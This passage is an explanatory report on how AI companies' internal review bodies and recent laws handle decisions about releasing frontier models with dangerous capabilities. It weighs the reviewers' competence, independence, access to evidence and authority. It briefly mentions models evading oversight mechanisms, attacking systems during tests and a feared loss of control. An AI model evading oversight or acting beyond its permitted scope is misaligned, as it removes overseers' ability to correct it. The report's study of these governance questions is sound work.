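# Can AI companies' internal review bodies judge dangerous capabilities they lack the expertise to evaluate?

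## What are internal review bodies, and who has the last word?

An internal review body is a committee, an officer or a group of directors inside an AI company that judges whether the risks of a frontier model are acceptable. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The body reviews a model before the company releases it to the public and, in some cases, before the company's own staff use it in their work. A reviewer may have to decide whether a chatbot could help someone with a little laboratory training make a known pathogen, or whether a system that writes software could also break into well-defended computer networks on its own.

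A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which of these capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, defined in the framework, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place, which a review body must finally accept or refuse.

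The threshold for severe harm varies, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

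The Preparedness Framework covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and has two thresholds in each. A model is "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In the first area, a model is High if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. A model is Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole production cycle through laboratory equipment without a human. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.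 Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, its rule is to stop developing the model.

A person or committee has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and whether the test results demonstrate it. Four criteria bear on whether they are fit to make that decision. *Competence* is whether they can understand the evidence. *Independence* is whether they are free to object, given who appoints and pays them. *Access* is whether they see the evidence that matters, and *authority* is whether their objection binds anyone.

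A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. A virologist without a vote may recognize a danger but be unable to stop the release, while a director with a veto may never be told about the danger. The common worry that internal review committees are judging things they do not understand is only about competence. Hiring more biologists will not fix a review that fails because management was free to ignore it.

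### One decision at OpenAI

OpenAI has published enough detail about its procedure for readers to follow it from start to finish, though the rules are changing. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it rated a model called Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The newer Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a deployment. That appendix, dated April 2025, is the fullest public statement of who has decision-making power.

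Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that might help with biological weapons. Someone must first decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model meant for outside users and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. It also covers agentic systems (ones that carry out long tasks by themselves) that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. OpenAI describes the SAG as an internal, cross-functional group of its leaders.

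The model then goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. For biology, domain experts wrote questions on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring and growing the material to formulating and releasing it. Some of the questions are about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software. Trying to draw out the most a model can do is called *elicitation*. OpenAI reasonably treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques than its testers did.

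Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. That could be an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study, an evaluation by an outside organisation, or anything else the SAG requests. The scores alone do not decide the finding. The SAG makes a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a reviewer who cannot tell a good biology test from a poor one has little basis for that judgment.

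OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. This is sensibly cautious, and it eases the difficulty by sparing reviewers from having to resolve every scientific doubt about what the model can do. But they must then judge whether the protections are good enough for a danger whose size they have not established.

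That stage depends on a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways this release could cause severe harm and the protections against each, gives evidence of how well those protections work, and assesses the remaining risk. In the biology case, the company might train the model to refuse, use automated monitors to block dangerous exchanges, or restrict some functions to users whose identity it has checked. The report should also disclose notable limitations in its information.

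The SAG weighs this against the Capabilities Report and the company's account of how the harm might happen, consulting experts when needed. It also considers the "baseline" risk from other companies' models that have already crossed the same thresholds. It may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger protections. The SAG is instructed to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk, which slightly favors deployment.

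The recommendation goes to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations" and is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". It can also act before the SAG has given a view, or without asking for one, since "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A shorter OpenAI announcement from the same day in April 2025 describes the same arrangement.

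So the SAG only advises on the outcome, but it decides matters that shape it: whether the framework covers a doubtful case, which threat models the company works from, and whether to demand a deep dive that might take weeks. OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so there would be a written record if the chief executive released a model after the SAG had found its safeguards insufficient. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The rules would allow such an override, though it would be awkward and quite possibly known inside the company.

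The SAG looks weaker on independence. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, which Leadership may renew, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The members are also leaders in the company whose product they are assessing. None of this shows that they hold back, and people who run safety teams often have strong views and professional reputations to protect. But members who object must do so to Leadership, which decides whether to reappoint them.

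Another provision lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Who makes these judgments matters a great deal in a competitive market, but the provision refers throughout to "we" and does not specify whether that means the SAG, the chief executive or the board.

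### The board committee above management

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's board, sits above the chief executive. OpenAI announced it in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. In September 2024 the company re-formed it without him and, as Fortune (2024) reported, gave it authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until safety concerns had been addressed.

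Descriptions of the committee's power differ. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, describes a more limited role. The SSC has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from Leadership, but only the board can reverse a decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, used weaker wording in an interview with O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with the attorney Tyler Whitmer, who had opposed the company's original restructuring plan, describes the committee's four members as able to block a release.

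These accounts are compatible if a request from the SSC is in practice an order backed by the full board. A power to delay a release until concerns are resolved also comes close to a veto if the committee itself decides when they are resolved. The framework allows the SSC to review a model but does not require its review or approval before release. The committee's authority therefore depends on its access to information, because directors who learn of a problem late, or from a summary that understates it, have no occasion to use their power, however strong it is.

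Outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has used this power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of how it judged its first Critical model safe enough to release, doesn't mention the SSC or the SAG and presents its conclusions as what "we believe".

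The committee's independence is better protected than the SAG's, largely because of two state governments. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the corporation's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security matters, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The rule also covers SSC members' actions and decisions. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) called this obligation the most important of the 20 concessions the two states secured.

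Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the corporation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter therefore attends the corporation's board meetings as an observer and receives its information on AI safety decisions. The separation is only partial. At the time of O'Brien's article, the other three SSC members also sat on the OpenAI board. The Foundation also holds a large equity stake in the company its committee oversees, so a costly delay would reduce the Foundation's own wealth. The mission-only rule is meant to keep directors from considering that loss, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it can, since directors rarely disclose their motives.

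A committee's staff may matter as much as its membership. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Part-time directors who rely on management to prepare everything they read have access only to the information management gives them.

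### How far the rules reach inside the company

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. It might attack other systems during a test, or an employee might steal it, so it matters whether review begins before release. OpenAI's two frameworks differ on this. The Preparedness Framework covers internal agents that advance the frontier. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a model rated Critical needs protection throughout development. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

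OpenAI's practice has been moving toward earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Research calls for containment in isolated environments, internal deployment for alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment for protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

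### Where other companies put the decision

At OpenAI, experts advise, the chief executive decides, and the board can step in. This is one of several designs. OpenAI's April 2025 framework can fairly be compared with those that five other developers had in force that year. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced the edition described here, so the comparison shows how the designs differ but may not reflect every rule in force at the end of 2026.

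At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether it could go ahead. Read literally, the policy required the officer's approval, while OpenAI does not need the approval of any individual member of its SAG. If the two decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who have the power to elect a majority of its board. The trustees could therefore change the directors over time, but the policy did not require their consent to a release.

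Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model that had reached a critical level of capability could become generally available. The "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate. On paper, this gave the body more than an advisory role, because it could block general release by withholding approval. The framework mentioned three councils that might fill this role but did not specify which would decide a given case. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

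At Microsoft and Meta, executives had the last word. Microsoft's staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to those officers' delegates, who made the final decision. Under Meta's framework, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI, the developer of Grok, relied more on numerical limits, such as a maximum rate at which the model may answer forbidden questions, and on assigning "risk owners" to particular dangers. Arguments in a meeting can't change whether a model meets a numerical limit. But the limit is only as good as the test behind it, and someone must still decide whether that test measures the danger.

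| Company and edition | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can veto | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board can reverse; SSC can delay a release | Frontier-advancing agents, and Critical models during development |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Responsible Scaling Officer, with internal and external feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two, read literally; board and Trust are informed first | In part: security rules apply to stored models before release |
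| Google DeepMind (February and September 2025) | Company councils, on the basis of a safety case | The "appropriate" governance body | The same body, by withholding approval | Large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff assessors | Executive officers or their delegates | No separate veto named | In part: a risk it cannot mitigate pauses development too |
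| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with a wider panel of reviewers | A leadership team | No separate veto named | In part: access limits at the high threshold, a halt at the critical one |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners | Not specified | No separate veto named | Unclear |

The designs differ most in what happens when the reviewer and the executive disagree. At OpenAI, the executive prevails unless the board intervenes. At Anthropic, under the 2025 text, a disagreement between the two signatories would have meant no decision. At Google DeepMind, the outcome depends on who sits on the council and how much its members' careers depend on the launch, and readers can't learn either from the framework alone.

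### Who the reviewers are

Little is public about the SAG, the OpenAI group that examines the evidence most closely. The Preparedness Framework names none of its members. It promises "a diversity of perspectives" but does not require any member to know biology, computer security or how models come to misbehave. The SAG may seek independent opinions from specialists in a relevant risk, such as biology, but does not have to. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company likewise "may" solicit outside input. A reader therefore cannot check the SAG's competence from the Preparedness Framework. The group may include excellent specialists, and the technical staff who prepare its reports certainly could, but even the position of those staff is disputed. As Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team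 in July 2026, and the company denies it.

More is known about the SSC. When it was reconstituted in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In November 2025 O'Brien still counted four members, including Kolter as chair and Nakasone. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and the SSC, and become a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. The announcement confirms Kolter as chair but names no other existing members, so the current membership of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman is inferred from the earlier lists.

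The committee is strong on machine learning itself. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and when he joined the board, OpenAI described his work as centred on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of classifiers. His work on robustness is directly useful because several of OpenAI's safeguards are classifiers, programs that sort dangerous requests from harmless ones. He has spent years studying how such programs fail, so he is well placed to question a report's claim that they work.

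Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed to the early work on training models from human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He has since worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He remains a senior adviser there, but in that role will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His chief concern is loss of control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Having written this before his first board meeting, he would find it hard to quietly approve a doubtful model. His appointment therefore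 matters for the board's independence as well as its competence, even though he is a former employee.

Nakasone, a retired general, has senior experience in cybersecurity. He commanded US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He would understand what an attack on critical systems involves and who might attempt one. But a career in command doesn't establish that he, or anyone else, can interpret a technical evaluation of a model that finds unknown software flaws. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer company Quora, and Seligman is a lawyer who was general counsel of Sony. Both can contribute a good deal to a board, including the habit of asking what a document leaves out, but neither has a background in any of the framework's risk areas.

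The SSC's gap in expertise is biology. No known member has a public career in microbiology, medicine, public health or biological weapons control, though Christiano's government work included evaluating capabilities with national security implications, which may have brought him close to the subject. Yet Kolter listed help with designing bioweapons among the questions facing the committee, and OpenAI thinks a Critical model in that area could contribute to millions of deaths. The directors appear to depend on what specialists below them or outside the company choose to report about this risk. Boards routinely rely on specialists in this way, and it can work if the specialists are good and bad news reaches the directors intact.

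The public record on other companies is even less complete. In October 2024, Anthropic named its co-founder and chief science officer, the theoretical physicist Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan has expertise in how models work and also a founder's interest in the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in mid-2025 came from global health, charity management and national security policy, and none was an AI researcher by profession. Google DeepMind disclosed the leaders of two of its councils in April 2025. Co-founder Shane Legg led the council on the safety of highly capable AI, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King led the one on responsibility and safety. The company did not give full membership lists. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft, Meta and xAI identified their decision-makers by role at most, so outsiders cannot tell whether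 anyone involved could have distinguished a dangerous biology result from a harmless one.

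## What do laws require of internal review, and do they require expertise?

The law mostly lets AI companies stay quiet about who their reviewers are. Three American states, the European Union, China and South Korea have adopted rules that affect how a company judges its own models, and in September 2026 the White House added a voluntary agreement. Most of these rules cover what a company must write down, publish and report. Some require expertise, but outside China they usually require it of the people who test the model or audit the company, and seldom of the committee that weighs the results.

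### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten subjects, two of which concern internal review. It must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and it must describe the "internal governance practices" that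 ensure its staff follow these procedures.

The statute does not require a committee. A company could comply by having its chief executive read the test results and decide alone, if its framework described this arrangement and the executive kept to it. The statute also sets no qualifications for reviewers, does not require them to be separate from the managers whose product they are judging, and gives them no right to see particular evidence. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

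The law has force because it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that skipped a review promised in its framework mostly risked embarrassment. Now the state Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, and critics have already alleged a breach of this kind over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

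This design gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which create much less legal exposure than precise ones. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company "may" solicit outside input, a provision that would be hard to breach. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop an inconvenient review step and explain the change afterwards, although outsiders would at least learn about it.

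SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms that require expertise to apply. Its threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, is close to the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. One route to such harm is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form. If a model explains why a virus culture keeps failing, someone must decide whether the explanation is expert-level and whether similar information is already in the journals. A virologist might be able to judge this, but the company is free to assign the decision to anyone.

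Competence could still matter in court. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that declared a model safe when nobody on its committee could interpret the biology results might have trouble meeting the second condition. But the Act does not list releasing a dangerous model after a poor review as a violation in itself.

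SB 53 does more to protect reviewers' freedom to object. Its whistleblower rules cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which should include most of an internal review body's staff. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

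Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This gives a board committee that depends on management for its information a second source. However, the channel is for serious warnings, so a biologist who merely thinks the testers chose the wrong experiment may have nothing that qualifies.

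The state itself receives fairly little information. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. These summaries are confidential, and the Act gives the office no power to block a deployment based on them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model, but the law's text supports its objection, as it provides for neither inspections nor audits. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence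 Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and called the regime "foundational but limited".

### New York wants more detail and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with text that closely follows California's law. The framework must cover the same ten subjects, and the law again does not require a review body or any qualifications.

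New York's Act differs from California's law in two ways that matter for internal review. First, it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A bare statement that senior leaders consider the test results might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Second, the Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, with power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make companies disclose who sits on their review bodies and what those people know. It is less clear whether the office could also make companies appoint better-qualified people, because the Act is mainly about disclosure.

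In other ways, New York's law is weaker than its earlier drafts, which included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's attorney general can sue for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois adopted both provisions that New York had dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent compliance audits. Parts of the law apply from January 2027, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. No company has yet had to undergo one of these audits.

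Of the three state laws, only the Illinois one sets a standard of competence. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This standard is fairly loose, because it concerns the firm's past hiring and doesn't require the firm to assign any particular expert to the audit. It also doesn't mention biology or computer security, where much of the difficult evidence lies.

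The rules on independence and access are stricter. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, although the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. It only has to give state officials a redacted copy of the finished report.

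The auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe or whether the committee was right to approve it. If a company promises in its framework that a committee will consider the biology results before release, an auditor can establish that the committee met and considered them without having to establish that anyone present understood them.

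The Illinois law also addresses the authority of internal reviewers, though not their expertise. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. An auditor who found that a safety officer had a title but no staff, or that executives routinely ignored the officer's advice, could report it there.

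### The European Union comes closest to designing a review system

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, accessing models and ordering recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale dangers that come with frontier abilities. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the American penalties.

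The Act gives little detail on how a company should organise its review. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides that detail. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

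Signatories must allocate responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation. The chapter describes an arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance:

- A committee of the board, or an independent council, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, including by conducting risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk.
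- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the process is adequate and reports to the overseeing body.

This is much closer to a designed system of review than anything in the American statutes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would fit the description of the overseeing body. It is harder to tell whether the company's Safety Advisory Group includes a separate monitoring executive, because OpenAI doesn't publish the group's membership. Anthropic chose its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule if he was meant to be the monitoring executive and also directed research. But the rule is only one way to meet the commitment, and a company can argue that a different structure suits it better.

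Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". A safety officer who could not get test results, or lacked the resources to repeat a doubtful experiment, would have grounds for complaint. On independence, the chapter requires a "healthy risk culture". Its example indicators include open challenge to decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. A determined company could probably produce evidence of some of these even if its risk culture were unhealthy.

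The Code is also stricter about expertise. Its third appendix requires teams that evaluate a model to combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant applied experience. A team testing for biological risk therefore needs someone who knows biology, whether the team is internal or external.

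For outside testing, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable, but it will tend to apply in the fields where experts are scarcest and a company's own staff are most likely to lack expertise. A company that relies on either exemption must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it uses an outside evaluator instead, it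 must explain its choice by reference to the qualification criteria.

The EU's system requires qualified people to produce the evidence, but these requirements do not extend to the committee that receives it. The executives responsible for the risk must be "suitable", and the overseeing body must be a board committee or suitably independent. The chapter does not require the people who decide what to do about the evidence to know biology, cybersecurity or machine learning.

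The AI Office could in principle catch a bad decision, because signatories must give it their framework and a report on each model, largely unredacted. They must also keep track of key decisions and provide evidence of them on request, so an executive who overruled a safety officer might later have to explain that decision. But the model report is due only when the product reaches the market, and the office may accept it up to 15 business days late if the company supplies an interim version. Unless the office moves very fast, it will therefore check the decision only after the product is on the market.

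The office also needs people who can assess the reports. In July 2025, before enforcement began, the independent experts who led the drafting of the text praised the office's technical staff but warned that there were too few of them. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they said they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also observed that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier, because everyone was busy with urgent deadlines. A regulator, like a company, may therefore lack enough expertise to judge the evidence it receives.

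### China requires committees, and South Korea permits them

China has the most direct rule on who sits on a review body. Its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts with a relevant scientific background and experts in fields such as ethics and law. Some members must come from outside the organisation. The organisation must also register the committee and its composition with the state on a national platform.

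Certain activities need a further review by outside experts, organised by a local or sectoral authority. The expert group must have at least five members, none from the original committee. This sensibly addresses the limits of a company's own panel, but the list of activities reflects different concerns from those in Western safety frameworks. The AI entries include systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health. A general-purpose chatbot that could help a novice make a pathogen does not clearly belong in either category. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI that also combine committee review with expert re-review.

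South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, allows AI companies and research bodies to establish an ethics committee but does not require it. A company that establishes one largely decides how it will work, but must include someone able to assess social and ethical questions and someone from outside the organisation. Skill in assessing ethical questions would not help much with a disputed cybersecurity test. The Act also requires developers of models above a set level of computing power to identify and reduce risks and to maintain a risk-management system, but it does not tie that duty to the ethics committee. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

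### The White House Accord

The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

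Oddly, the companies are to have their safety teams and auditors in place a month before the standards exist. Auditors can use that month to learn how a company works. But if the standards include qualifications for the safety team, some companies may already have hired people who don't meet them. If the standards don't include qualifications, the Accord will add another layer of procedure to the one the states have built. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that broke its commitments would face political pressure. That pressure may be strong, since the administration also buys AI and regulates exports.

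### Procedure and competence compared

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Internal review body | Who must be qualified | Access to evidence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required; the company describes its own practice | Nobody | No guarantee for reviewers | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not required; described "in detail" | Nobody | No guarantee for reviewers | Attorney general and a new state office; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
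| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Not required; auditor assesses internal controls | The outside auditor | Auditor sees unredacted material | Attorney General; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a binding Act | Board committee or independent council, in the model arrangement | Evaluation teams, inside and outside the company | Appropriate information and resources for those responsible | European Commission, under the AI Act |
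| China's ethics review measures | In force | Required in sensitive areas | Committee members and re-review experts | Applicant submits plans, risks and safeguards | National, local and sectoral authorities |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Optional | At least one member, in social and ethical assessment | Left to the company | Science ministry; fines on hold at first |

Legislators had some reason to concentrate on procedure. Officials can check from documents whether a company held a review, but it is harder to check whether the reviewers understood what they read. California's legislature also wrote in its findings that policymakers can "leverage industry expertise", which is reasonable because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. No established credential exists for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, and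 a company could easily satisfy a rule requiring a biologist on every committee by appointing one and ignoring their advice.

Illinois wrote an expertise standard for auditors and the EU's drafters wrote one for evaluators, so the difficulty of writing a standard cannot fully explain why neither set one for the people who accept the residual risk. Those people are often chief executives and directors, and governments are generally reluctant to tell companies whom to appoint to such positions. There is also a reasonable argument that executives and directors don't need to be specialists, as long as specialists advise them and they know when to worry.

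The EU's approach depends on that argument, and the American state laws hardly address it. Under any of the four Western regimes, a company could lawfully release a model that had come close to a biological threshold even if nobody on the committee that reviewed it had studied biology. In the EU, a signatory would normally need to have had qualified people run the tests beforehand, while a company in California would need only to have described its procedure accurately and followed it.

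## What must a reviewer know to judge a dangerous capability?

Executives and directors who rely on specialists need to know enough to tell when the specialists' evidence should worry them. How much they need to know depends on the danger. Someone with no technical training can watch a model break into a computer, but hardly anyone at an AI company is legally allowed to know what a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons looks like.

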